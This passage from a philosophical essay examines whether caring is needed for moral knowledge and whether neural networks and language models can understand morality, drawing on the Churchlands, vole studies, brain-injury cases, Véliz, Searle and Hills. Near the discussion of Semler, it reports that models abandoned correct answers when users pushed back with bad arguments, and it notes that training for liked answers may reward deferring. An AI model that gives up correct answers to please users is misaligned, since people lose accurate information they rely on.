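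Attachment also gives the young a reason to learn how their group behaves. Churchland writes in *2016 AAAS Induction* (2020) that approval feels good and disapproval feels bad. Children also copy their parents and siblings, often without noticing. They form habits that hold back some actions and prompt others, even against their own interests. A conscience emerges as the brain learns the group's norms and uses them to solve social problems.

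Habits do not settle every case. Someone deciding whether to tell her elderly father to stop driving has to weigh his safety, his pride, other people on the road and what her sister will say. In *The Nature of Moral Motivation* (2019), Patricia Churchland asks how a brain gets from such constraints to one reasonable decision, such as to lie in one situation but not in another. She admits that neuroscience cannot yet answer this question and that she does not know what reasoning is.

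Much of this fits Paul Churchland's theory. Her 2010 article defines conscience as a set of socially approved responses to "prototypical circumstances". But his map places cheating in the region for bad actions without explaining why anyone should mind cheating. On her account, a child minds because she risks losing the approval of people she loves.

It is less clear that the account explains moral knowledge, as opposed to moral concern. Attachment favours one's own family, and a mother who takes another child's medicine to give to her own child is acting from attachment. Patricia Churchland says that institutions such as trade, courts and religions later regulated trust among unrelated people. That describes how concern spread beyond the family, but not whether it should have spread or how far. A person could care deeply and still answer those questions badly.

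### What the voles showed

Patricia Churchland had meant to stay away from moral philosophy. In her autobiographical chapter, she recalls changing her mind in 2007 after hearing the neuroscientist Larry Young talk about voles. Montane voles part after mating, whereas prairie voles form lasting pairs and the father helps with the young. Both species have the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin in their brains, but prairie voles have many more receptors, the molecules through which a hormone acts on a cell, in two regions involved in reward. The extra oxytocin receptors are in the nucleus accumbens, and the extra vasopressin receptors are in the ventral pallidum.

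Drug experiments suggested that the difference in receptors helped cause the difference in behaviour. Researchers typically house a male and a female together, then let one choose between its partner and a stranger. A bonded vole spends most of its time with its partner. According to *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment* (Berendzen and Manoli, 2022), drugs that block either hormone disrupt this preference, and giving voles the hormones can produce it when they would not normally bond. The vasopressin evidence comes largely from males. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, a review, cites experiments in which blocking one type of vasopressin receptor before mating kept males from preferring their partners and from attacking strangers.

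Patricia Churchland said in *On Neuroscience and Morality*, an Undark interview about her book *Conscience*, that oxytocin "turns out to be essential for attachment". Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) later tested this in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, using gene editing to breed three lines of voles with no working oxytocin receptor. After a week together, these voles preferred their partners just as ordinary voles do. Devanand Manoli, who led the work, told Drug Discovery News in *Animals build social relationships without oxytocin receptors* that the team had expected the genetic results to agree with the earlier drug studies.

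Berendzen and Manoli consider several explanations. The drugs may have acted on other targets besides the oxytocin receptor. Or a vole that lacks the receptor from conception may develop another route to the same behaviour, while an adult that suddenly loses the use of it doesn't have time to. Zebrafish show a similar pattern. Reducing the activity of certain genes damages their blood vessels, but removing those genes has no obvious effect because other genes compensate.

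Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, tested the animals earlier in their pairing and found that the receptor does make a difference. Ordinary females preferred their partners after six hours together and ordinary males after five days, but voles without the receptor did not. The difference had disappeared by one day for females and seven days for males. Even then, females without the receptor were friendlier to unfamiliar males than ordinary females were.

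In *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026) recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens while the animals met. Females without the receptor showed less interest in a new male, and their nucleus accumbens responded more weakly when they sniffed him. Once they had bonded, their responses to him looked normal. Males without the receptor were more sociable than usual with new females. Each group had only eight to eleven animals.

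Friendship seems to depend on the oxytocin receptor more than mating does. The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships* describes work by Annaliese Beery's group in which females without the receptor struggled to befriend other females and lost track of their friends in a group. Beery told Robert Sanders of UC Berkeley that oxytocin matters more for whom the voles are social with than for how social they are.

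Oxytocin affects how quickly voles bond and how selective they are, but calling it "essential for attachment" was too strong. This is compatible with Patricia Churchland's wider theory, which requires only that mammals become attached somehow. She was also more cautious about the human evidence than that interview suggests, having co-written a 2013 paper on problems with measuring oxytocin in people. The larger gap is between vole attachment and morality, because a vole that stays with its mate has shown nothing about fairness, promises or the treatment of strangers, whom bonded voles attack.

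The knockout results bear on whether machines could care, because they are evidence against the idea that caring needs one particular chemical. The voles formed nearly the same bond through another mechanism. But that mechanism still operated in a vole's brain, with its other hormones and its capacity for distress, so the experiments do not show that a system without any of these could care.

### Boswell and EVR

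Brain injuries offer a more direct test of whether moral knowledge and caring can exist separately. Paul Churchland used the cases of two patients studied by the neurologists Antonio and Hanna Damasio. One, known as Boswell, had lost parts of both temporal lobes to an infection and could remember nothing from more than about forty seconds before. He also could not "see evil" in pictures. When shown a scene that most people would find threatening, he missed the anger or fear in the faces and made up an innocent explanation.

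Boswell's eyes worked normally. Churchland places the fault about a dozen layers of neurons behind the retina, in a region that helps to identify faces and their expressions. His theory predicts this if moral perception depends on trained connections deep in the visual system. But Boswell could no longer recognise film stars or presidents either, so he may have lost a general ability to read faces, which moral perception often relies on.

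He still had his manners. Patricia Churchland reports that he shook her hand and asked where she was from, and that for the first few minutes nobody would have noticed anything wrong. But when she asked whether he had ever been married, he answered, "It's hard to say." Social skill evidently has parts that can fail separately, which fits Paul Churchland's picture of character as a profile of many skills.

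The other patient, EVR, is harder for him to explain. EVR was a respected accountant and a devoted father until, in his mid-forties, surgeons removed a tumour from the front of his brain. His IQ was still 140. Within six months he had lost his job through irresponsibility, and he went on to make ruinous financial decisions. His wife divorced him, and a brief second marriage also failed. The operation had damaged the ventromedial frontal cortex, above the eyes, and its connections to the amygdala, a structure involved in fear.

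In *Preserved Access and Processing of Social Knowledge* (1991), Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested what EVR still knew. They asked him to think of solutions to social problems, foresee the consequences of actions, and reason about moral dilemmas. He did as well as healthy people or better. Yet after listing many possible actions in one session, he said he still would not know what to do.

EVR had lost much of his moral knowledge if such knowledge is skilled conduct, but had kept it if it is what his test answers showed. Churchland could say that the tests measured only knowledge that can be put into words, and that EVR had lost the know-how. The tests were certainly easier than life, since they described each problem for him, gave him time, and required nothing of him afterwards. But his answers went beyond reciting rules, because he produced new solutions and predicted how people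 would react. Churchland himself counts both skills among the virtues.

A better reply is that moral knowledge consists of several skills and EVR kept some of them. This fits the evidence, but it means someone can have much of moral knowledge and still fail to live by it. It also makes the case weaker evidence about morality in particular, because most of EVR's failures were imprudent rather than cruel or dishonest.

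### Somatic markers and the card game

Antonio Damasio explained such cases with the somatic-marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out badly, the brain links that kind of choice with the unpleasant bodily state that followed, such as a tight stomach or a racing heart. The next time the option comes up, the brain revives the feeling, or a trace of it, before any careful reasoning. This steers the person away from some options and leaves fewer to think about. On this view, EVR could still list his options, but none felt worse than another.

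Damasio's group tested the idea with a card game, described in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara and colleagues, 1994). Players draw from four decks, without knowing how the decks differ. In two of them every card wins $100, but some cards also carry heavy penalties. In the other two every card wins only $50, and the penalties are smaller. Over ten cards the results are:

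bad deck: 10 × $100 − $1,250 = −$250
good deck: 10 × $50 − $250 = +$250

Healthy players tried all the decks, were drawn to the high winnings, and then moved to the good decks as their losses mounted. Patients with brain damage like EVR's kept returning to the bad decks.

In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), Bechara and colleagues also measured skin sweating, a sign of emotional arousal. Before they could say what was wrong with the bad decks, healthy players began to sweat when about to reach for one, and began to avoid them. The patients showed no such warning response. Three of the six eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them, which looks like a small-scale version of EVR's predicament.

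Later experiments weakened the explanation. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004), Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players in more detail and found that those who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, so the feeling need not have come before the knowledge.

Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) identified another problem in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage in Humans*. The bad decks begin with wins, so players learn to like them and then have to change their minds. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people. The patients' difficulty may therefore have been in dropping a preference when the deck started losing, which need not involve a missing bodily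 signal.

EVR's collapse is still striking, but these results make it less certain that he lacked feeling. A failure to revise what one has learned about rewards would also ruin a career and a marriage. Researchers could determine whether an artificial network has that fault without deciding whether it feels anything.

### From feelings to machines

If caring is what makes right and wrong matter to people, one could argue that they don't matter to an artificial network, which has no body to keep alive, no young and no friends. It may classify an act as cruel, but cruelty would be no worse to it than a rock's echo was to the network that told rocks from mines.

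Patricia Churchland's account seems to lead to this conclusion, but she has not drawn it. She told Jones-Dilworth that having a conscience is basically having the emotions and motives to help another. In her autobiographical chapter she writes that AI machines have no motivations or emotions and do not tend offspring. Together these statements imply that such machines have no conscience. But she leaves open whether such differences make their intelligence different from a rat's in kind or only in degree.

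She was just as cautious in TechTalks' *Will artificial intelligence have a conscience?* (2020). She said that animals cannot learn about the world without feelings of reward and punishment, but when it came to whether artificial networks can, "We just don't know." A network can produce complicated results without proteins or membranes, and nobody has established what else it can do without. Engineers might have to build in something like emotions, and she thought they might succeed. Her main doubt was that artificial networks work somewhat like the cortex, the brain's outer layer, but lack the older structures beneath it. A person with a perfect cortex and none of those structures could do almost nothing.

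In *Moral zombies*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021) compares algorithms to an imaginary creature from the philosophy of mind, a zombie that behaves exactly as a person does but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and apologise for its mistakes without feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz thinks it could not be a moral agent, meaning someone who can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what they do. She argues that algorithms cannot be moral agents either, because they lack sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain.

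Véliz's argument concerns both understanding and motivation. Suppose you ask a zombie to stop standing on your foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but it has never felt pain, so Véliz doubts it is responding to your reason. On motivation, she follows David Hume in holding that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. A being has to care about something, and she thinks only a being with feelings can care. In her view, an algorithm's values are at most items on a list with numbers attached.

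The claim about understanding cannot require having felt the same pain, and Véliz grants that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. People born unable to feel physical pain are a harder case. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, found that such people recognised pain in faces about as well as others did, but tended to underrate injuries when they could not see an expression or hear a cry. They had felt fear and grief, however, so Véliz can say that some experience of suffering is enough. A language model has many descriptions of pain but may have no experience of suffering to compare them with.

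Véliz also answers the objection that acting like a moral agent is all there is to being one. She doubts that an algorithm could fully match human judgement, because it follows instructions that stand in for moral reasons. An instruction never to make people cry would rule out vaccinating children, and no list of exceptions would be complete. This argument counts against hand-written rules, but a trained network does not consult a list. Véliz herself says that morality is more a matter of know-how than of knowing that something is so, and Churchland thought networks were good at know-how. She also wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. People now routinely get language models to change an answer by giving them reasons, though it is disputed whether the models grasp these as reasons.

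Her other answer is that blaming algorithms would let the people who build and use them escape responsibility. That is a good reason to keep those people accountable, but it is irrelevant to whether a machine could know that something is wrong. *Are current AIs moral agents?* separates these issues. It rejects the argument from sentience but still denies that current systems are moral agents, on grounds of responsibility.

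### Caring as a role

The best reply to Véliz is that caring may be a role that a state plays within a system. A father who cares about his daughter notices when she is unhappy, weighs her needs against his own plans, keeps doing so when it is inconvenient, and tries to make amends when he fails her. If some state in a machine led it to do all this for the people it dealt with, on this view the machine would care about them, whatever the state was made of.

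Patricia Churchland's evolutionary account gives the reply some support, since natural selection favoured attachment because of what it made parents do. So does her criticism of the original zombie argument. She objects that we can't learn whether a creature with a brain like hers and no experiences could exist by imagining one. If its brain were exactly like hers, she would expect it to be conscious. Something similar might hold for a machine that played the whole role of caring, although its workings could differ from a brain's in ways that matter.

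Véliz would answer that the father also suffers when his daughter does, and that nothing would be at stake for him if he didn't. People who disagree about whether caring requires suffering may still agree on everything a machine does. But the role of caring is demanding enough that we can exclude many systems without settling that dispute. Producing sympathetic sentences is a small part of the role, and a model that drops its concern for someone as soon as a user rephrases the request does not fill it.

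Caring might be needed to acquire moral knowledge, to hold it once acquired, or to act on it, and how much the view matters depends on which of these is meant.

The evidence that people need to care in order to acquire moral knowledge comes partly from injuries in infancy. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999), in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex*, studied two adults whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged before they were sixteen months old. They behaved irresponsibly, as EVR did, but they also reasoned poorly about moral dilemmas, mainly in terms of avoiding punishment, which he did not. The contrast suggests that EVR's emotions had helped him learn what he later retained without them, though two cases are few and early damage may disturb learning in ways unrelated to feeling. Guarini's network learned its verdicts from an error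 signal and felt nothing, so perhaps only creatures that learn as we do need to care. But a person supplied the verdicts in its training examples, and there might have been no such examples if nobody had ever cared about anything.

EVR is also evidence that people can hold moral knowledge without the normal emotional responses. Psychopaths, whom Patricia Churchland describes as lacking guilt and strong attachments, provide more evidence. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) gave prisoners a list of acts, told them that people would consider half of the acts wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to identify that half. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, though some of the component traits did. Véliz replies that psychopaths can report what others think is wrong but have no moral convictions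 of their own. This may be true, and it would mean that they lack something important. But the prisoners still had to work out which acts were in which half, and a person can know that an act is wrong without being troubled by it.

Caring matters most clearly for action. EVR could describe a sensible course of action without following it, and psychopaths can recognize that an act is wrong and still do it. People seem to need some lasting concern to connect what they know with what they do. In a machine, training might make that connection without any feeling, by rewarding the system for acting on its moral judgments as well as for making correct ones. Researchers can test whether training has done this in language models by studying their conduct, without first deciding whether the models feel.

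## Whether judging cases correctly amounts to moral understanding

Guarini's network classified new killings much as its trainer would have, but it could not give reasons why any of them was wrong. EVR could reason about moral dilemmas as well as healthy people do, yet he managed his own life badly. Philosophers disagree about which of these abilities moral understanding requires. By Churchland's definition, a network understands a situation to some extent just by placing it in the right category. The philosopher Alison Hills holds that moral understanding requires a set of abilities involving reasons, including the ability to explain.

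### Understanding as assimilation to a prototype

For Churchland, understanding a situation means assimilating it to a learned prototype, as in the lunchroom example. The prototype brings expectations about what will happen and what might help. Understanding comes in degrees because a prototype can hold more or less information. By this standard, the sonar network understands very little, if anything, and Guarini's network not much more. The sonar network assimilates a new echo to its prototype for mines, but that prototype contains only how mines typically sound, and nothing about explosions or what a ship should do next. Guarini's network classifies a killing for revenge as impermissible, but it has learned nothing about grief, the police or what the victim's family may do.

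A language model has far more to draw on. Given the lunchroom story, a current model can predict that Michael will be upset, that Johnny may deny everything, and that a quiet word might work better than a public scolding. If an internal category that works like a prototype produces these predictions, the model meets Churchland's definition, but the predictions alone don't establish that it has such a category.

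Matthew Brown argues on the Blog of the APA that Churchland's framework applies to language models. Churchland worked out its core ideas for artificial networks and extended them to brains on the hypothesis that brains work similarly. So the framework can still describe artificial networks even if they are poor models of the brain. A network trained on human writing should form a map of the patterns in it. Since much of this writing records what people know about the world, Brown expects the map to contain some of that knowledge.

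Brown uses Churchland's account to answer people who deny that language models can reason or know anything. If Churchland is right, reasoning is the transformation of one activation pattern into another, so language models could reason without the sentence-like steps and logical norms that some critics require. The activation space would itself be a model of the world, so language models would also have something to base their claims on, which other critics deny.

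This argument is conditional, and Brown allows that Churchland's views may not survive closer scrutiny. It also sets a low bar for understanding unless the map has to be accurate, since a network trained on nonsense transforms activation patterns too. Brown's reservation about second-hand knowledge bears on this accuracy. People write more about betrayals than about the many promises they keep, so a map learned from text may be distorted in ways that a child's is not. Still, most people alive today know about trench warfare only from books and films, and many of them understand quite well what was terrible about it. But they bring their own experience of fear and pain to what they read, and a language model may have none.

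### The Chinese Room

John Searle thought that even perfect answers would not show understanding. In the magazine article *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle, 1990), he restates an argument he first published in 1980. He imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols, although he knows no Chinese. People outside pass in more symbols, and he chooses which symbols to pass back by following a rule book in English that identifies them only by their shapes. The rules are so good that his replies read like a native speaker's. If someone asks for his favourite colour, he may reply that it is blue without knowing that anyone mentioned colour.

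Searle's Chinese room could also give moral advice. Suppose a woman outside asks whether to tell her sister about an affair, and Searle hands back symbols that amount to a wise and tactful answer. He has moral understanding of his own, but he used none of it to produce the answer.

Searle used the story to argue that running a program is never enough, by itself, to give something a mind. Computer programs handle symbols purely by their form, without regard to meaning, while minds have contents, since thoughts are about things. Handling symbols by their form is not the same as grasping their meaning and does not guarantee it. Searle still accepted that a machine can think, because he regarded the brain as one that does, and he left open whether people might build another out of different materials.

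Paul and Patricia Churchland replied to Searle in the same issue of the magazine with *Could a Machine Think?* (1990). They agree that the man's room does not understand Chinese, but object that Searle's premise about form and meaning already contains most of the conclusion he needs to prove.

The Churchlands illustrate the fault with an invented argument about light. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic might have answered that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces alone neither amount to luminance nor guarantee it. To demonstrate this, the critic moves a magnet around in a dark room. Maxwell's theory implies that this produces electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays dark. The critic would have been wrong, because the magnet does produce waves, but the hand moves it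 too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, for eyes to detect them. Likewise, the Churchlands argue, someone who sees no understanding in a room full of symbols may only be showing the limits of their imagination.

The Churchlands also claim that Searle's argument does not touch neural networks, because these transform activation patterns and don't follow rules for handling symbols. Searle had anticipated this with a Chinese gym, in which many people who know no Chinese play the parts of the units and connections. The Churchlands point out that no single neuron understands English either. They add that a fair simulation would need one person for each of the brain's connections:

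10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each = 10¹⁴ people,

which is more than the population of ten thousand Earths. If anyone did assemble such a system, they would expect it to think, though they say there is no guarantee.

Searle answers that whatever a network computes in parallel, one man could compute step by step. He is right, and this matters for language models, which run on ordinary digital hardware. Someone with enough paper and a very long life could do all of a model's multiplications by hand and write out its Chinese reply without understanding a word. So the Churchlands cannot exempt networks from his argument just because of how they are built. They have to rely on their more general point that the man's ignorance doesn't settle what the whole system understands. Searle replies that he could memorise the entire rule book, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand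 Chinese. But a process can go on in a person's head without the person understanding it, so the memorised version is not decisive either.

Searle also rejects the comparison with light because electromagnetic waves have physical effects, while symbols have none of their own. He adds that the symbols in the room could equally well stand for chess moves or stock-market predictions. Churchland's theory partly answers this. If a network's map has meaning because similarities within it match similarities in the world, few other readings would preserve the match. For example, the advice about the affair would probably produce illegal moves if it were read as chess. Searle would say that the match still exists only for someone who looks at both the map and the world.

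The luminous room shows that the Chinese Room does not prove that networks are incapable of understanding, but it gives no reason to think that any network does understand. The Churchlands did not think that convincing conversation would be enough, and they agreed with Searle that it matters how a system produces its answers. People can accept Searle's argument and still assess what a machine does. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, draws on Searle to say that language models simulate moral behaviour without genuine understanding, but still proposes ten functional criteria for judging them, including sensitivity to context.

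### Hills's six abilities

Hills's account requires more of a moral judge than Churchland's definition does, and it is easier to test than Searle's. Suppose Ruth has promised to drive her neighbour Sam to a hospital appointment. That morning she feels tired, stays in bed and doesn't phone him, and he misses the appointment. Ruth acted wrongly, because she had given her word and Sam was relying on it. According to Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), quoted in Semler's *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), someone who understands this has six abilities.

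| Ability | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | See the point when told that Sam was relying on her |
| Explain in one's own words | Say that he had no time to find another lift |
| Reach the conclusion from the reasons | Hear about the promise and Sam's reliance, and conclude that she acted wrongly |
| Do the same in a similar case | Conclude that a babysitter who fails to turn up acts wrongly |
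| Find the reasons, given the conclusion | Hear that Ruth acted wrongly, and pick out the promise and not her tiredness |
| Do the same in a similar case | Hear that the babysitter acted wrongly, and say why |

Hills wants more than correct verdicts because a person can get those by asking. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa discusses Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat but realises that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking them through, Eleanor takes someone else's word that it is wrong. She may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she wouldn't know what to say about leather or oysters. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* explains that Hills thinks a person who understands is her own moral compass, while someone like Eleanor only has access to one.

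Another worry concerns motive. Kant thought morality requires acting because of one's duty, not merely in line with it. If Eleanor gives up meat only because someone told her to, she seems to fall short of this. Kenneth Boyd discusses the worry in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* and notes Hills's suggestion that grasping the reasons would let a person meet Kant's standard.

Like Eleanor, Guarini's network was given verdicts without reasons. He trained it on which killings were permissible, but not on why. Eleanor would have to go back to her adviser about leather, whereas the network classified new cases without further help. It could get from the features of a case to a verdict, which is part of what Hills requires for moral understanding. But it could neither take in nor produce an explanation, which she also requires.

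Language models learn from explanations as well as verdicts, like a pupil whose teachers give reasons. Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony*, distinguishes transmission, in which the learner takes the teacher's word and gains second-hand knowledge, from propagation, in which the learner gains first-hand knowledge. Boyd similarly argues that testimony can produce moral understanding when speaker and listener cooperate and the listener does not simply defer. A model may therefore have learned from others in either way, as children do.

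Whether a model defers depends on how it reaches its verdicts now. It might condemn Ruth because its training has made it sensitive to broken promises and to the people who rely on them. Or it might in effect predict what most people would say about Ruth, like an adult who answers every moral question by imagining what her mother would say. The two methods give the same verdict where people judge well but differ where most people share a mistake. Training that rewards a model for answers people like could encourage the second method.

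In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), Sliwa argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. Sliwa thinks Hills's list is too narrow and cannot account for the importance of first-hand experience. A man whose business partner has cheated him may understand betrayal better than before, though he could already have given all the same reasons. This view suits Churchland, because it grants understanding to someone who notices that a joke is humiliating a guest but can't say how. It also drops the demand for explanations, which language models are good at giving, and gives more weight to experience, which they may not have.

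Hills has since come closer to Churchland on one point. In *Is moral understanding a kind of moral vision?* (2024), she calls it promising to identify moral understanding with moral perception. If seeing what is wrong with an act can count as grasping why it is wrong, a person with trained moral perception might understand more than they can explain.

### The dispute over language models

The simplest objection to moral understanding in language models, that they only predict the next word, commits what Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the redescription fallacy. It mistakes the goal of a system's training for a complete account of what the system does, and it overlooks the later training that gives a model other goals. A network could become good at predicting stories about promises by representing who promised what to whom. We would have to study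 the trained network to find out whether it has done so.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) review research on the internal workings of models. They conclude that models form structures comparable to human understanding of concepts, facts and principles, and don't just track which words occur together. But they also stress that models differ profoundly from people, in part because models have "parallel mechanisms", meaning that several processes can contribute to one answer. A model might therefore have one mechanism sensitive to the right consideration and another sensitive to something irrelevant.

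The philosopher Seth Lazar makes a bolder case based on what models can do. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he separates the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them, and thinks the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. He encourages sceptics to put their own dilemmas to a model. Doing so may well impress them, but it doesn't reveal what produced the answers. Lazar leaves open whether models act for the right reasons, and whether a system that learns moral reasoning through rewards acquires the right kind of moral knowledge.

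A more systematic test used 500 dilemmas for which philosophers had written rubrics, lists of points that a good analysis should make. Models that were asked only to discuss the dilemmas missed many of these points. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought the comparison unfair because nobody had asked the models for a complete list. They had models write their own rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas. Three leading models covered 83.6 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points, compared with 68 to 72 percent in their free discussions. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 percent of the philosophers' rubrics were not general enough to meet the test's requirements. Rewriting those rubrics raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

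These results are good evidence that models can identify morally relevant considerations, as Hills requires, but weaker evidence of anything more. Mistral 7B, a small and much older model, covered 85.7 percent of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Either the small model knows about as much of what matters morally as a leading one, or listing considerations is too easy to tell them apart. Their scores did differ in free discussion, where Mistral got 54 percent and Gemini 72. Zhu and Lazar say that writing a rubric shows what a model knows, and that organising the points into a reasonable answer is a separate ability.

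Semler makes the fullest case against moral understanding in language models, in a doctoral thesis supervised by Hills and Carissa Véliz. Semler does not think understanding requires consciousness, and defends that view separately in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. Semler argues that the models' apparent abilities are shallow. In one experiment Semler cites, models answered difficult questions correctly, then often gave up the right answer when a user objected with a bad argument. Someone who could really follow explanations would have noticed that the objection failed.

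Much of Semler's other evidence is out of date. It includes failures at long multiplication and multi-step puzzles by models from 2024 or earlier, but Millière and Buckner report that leading models now match or exceed people on tests of advanced mathematics. A general inability to reason in steps is therefore no longer a good reason to deny that models have moral understanding. Semler also argues that a model that mentions Sam's reliance in its answer may not have treated it as a reason in reaching that answer, and this argument does not depend on how capable the model is.

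Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, explain why people tend to miss this gap. We perceive a mind behind fluent, responsive language because we normally hear it only from creatures with minds. They call this "linguistic pareidolia", since it resembles seeing faces in clouds. They claim that the perception goes beyond the evidence, but not that it is always mistaken.

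Some evidence suggests that the gap is real. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined the moral explanations of 13 models using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages, which run from avoiding punishment up to following general principles. Some models gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices, and all of them reasoned far more uniformly across dilemmas than people do. This suggests that the high-stage explanations are partly a learned style. But people's explanations sometimes fail to match their motives too, as the bystander studies showed, so a mismatch alone does not prove that understanding is absent.

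Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If so, a model cannot give a moral reason at all. When it prints "Sam was relying on her", it has explained nothing, although its reader may learn something. This would undermine any claim that models meet Hills's demand for explanations. It is less of a problem for Churchland's definition, under which a wolf can understand a situation without saying anything meaningful. The argument also depends on a strict view of intention, and someone who defines caring by its role within a system could define intending the same way.

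Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, bases a similar conclusion on accountability. On this view, giving a reason means making a commitment that others can challenge and bearing the consequences if it fails, and in a conversation with a model only the human does this. Fenoglio adds that no behaviour could show otherwise, because giving reasons depends on the speaker's position in a shared practice, not on any capacity. This explains well why a company can't shift the blame for bad advice onto its chatbot, but it is less convincing about understanding. Societies have often refused to hear some people as witnesses, and those people still understood what others did to them. Fenoglio could reply that they still answered to one another. Even so, it seems odd that no discovery about what goes on inside a system could bear on whether it grasps a reason.

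*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) says that current models have substantial "functional understanding" in limited areas, shown in how they generalise and reason, but lack the kind of understanding that comes with experience. This view is close to what Churchland's definition would allow.

### One broken promise

Suppose a system's verdict on the story of Ruth and Sam is that Ruth acted wrongly, and its explanation is that Sam was relying on her and she could at least have phoned. A researcher then changes only the colour of Ruth's car, from blue to red, and the verdict becomes that she did nothing wrong.

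By Churchland's definition, the system seems to have understood the first story, because it assimilated the case to broken promises and had suitable expectations. How much it understood of the second story depends on what it now expects. If it still predicts that Sam will be angry and advises Ruth to apologise, it is still applying most of the prototype, and only its verdict departs from it. If it expects Sam not to mind, then the colour of a car partly determines what the system counts as a broken promise.

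The system does not seem to have understood the first story, since its correct verdict depended on the car being blue. Churchland could reply that assimilation has to be accurate, and that a prototype sensitive to colour is a bad one. That is reasonable, but it requires a standard for which similarities matter morally, and the idea of a prototype does not provide one.

On Hills's account, the system failed to draw the right conclusion from the same reasons. One failure does not show that it lacks the ability, because even a good translator sometimes mistranslates a sentence. To use invented numbers, such a lapse could happen if the system gives −1.0 for a broken promise and +0.8 for the excuse of tiredness, and calls an act wrong when the total is below zero. The total here is −0.2, so it calls the act wrong. If a red car wrongly adds 0.3, the total rises to +0.1 and the system no longer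 calls the act wrong.

| Ruth's situation | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tired, blue car | −1.0 + 0.8 = −0.2 | Wrong |
| Tired, red car | −1.0 + 0.8 + 0.3 = +0.1 | Not wrong |
| Well rested, red car | −1.0 + 0.3 = −0.7 | Wrong |

This system gives the promise a good deal of weight in every case. It has learned something about promises, along with something silly about cars that changes the verdict only in close cases. Another system might ignore the promise and condemn Ruth because the story has a gloomy tone. It could give the same verdict and explanation for the first story while understanding nothing about promises.

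The explanation does not help to tell the two systems apart. Hills asks for the ability to explain why the act was wrong, not how one came to judge it wrong. "Sam was relying on her" correctly explains why the act was wrong even if his reliance had no effect on the verdict. If each of the six abilities counted separately, a system could have them all while producing its explanations and verdicts by unconnected mechanisms. Hills presumably means the abilities to work together, since a person whose reasons never affected her judgements would hardly be her own moral compass. Sliwa's account also requires the reasons to affect the verdict, because a verdict that would have changed if the paintwork had been different was right partly by accident, and so does not amount to knowing right from wrong.

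People are also swayed by things that should not matter. Semler replies that people are generally sensitive to moral features across a wide range of situations, so human imperfection is very different from a machine's incapacity. If so, the difference is still one of degree, and researchers have to measure it. For example, MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that several models did significantly worse than people when irrelevant details surrounded the relevant features.

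A better test of the system would change Ruth's story in ways that do matter. Sam might release her from the promise, her child might fall seriously ill that morning, or she might phone at seven and find him another driver. The verdict and the explanation should change to fit each new story, but neither should change when only the car does. A system that passed many tests like this on unfamiliar stories would have most of what Hills asks for. Searle would still deny that it understood anything, since his argument allows for perfect performance.

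## Whether a trained network can track moral truth

Even if a system changed its verdict on Ruth only when something important changed, it would have learned from someone what was important. A different teacher could have taught it that rank or skin colour matters. Networks learn whatever their training rewards, and children often do too. Someone who grows up in a segregated town acquires a rich set of social prototypes. He knows at a glance who may sit where, and he notices when a stranger breaks the local code. A courtier to an absolute monarch may have even finer skills, and can tell from the depth of a bow who has lost favour. Neither could put most of this into words, and both get on well with the people whose opinion counts. If moral knowledge is skill at reading and managing social life, both seem to have it.

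Most people would say that the racist and the courtier have only learned to conform. A skill is moral knowledge only if it tracks moral truth, meaning that its verdicts depend on what is right or wrong and not just on what other people approve of. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks. Someone who rejects realism still needs a way to tell good moral training from bad.

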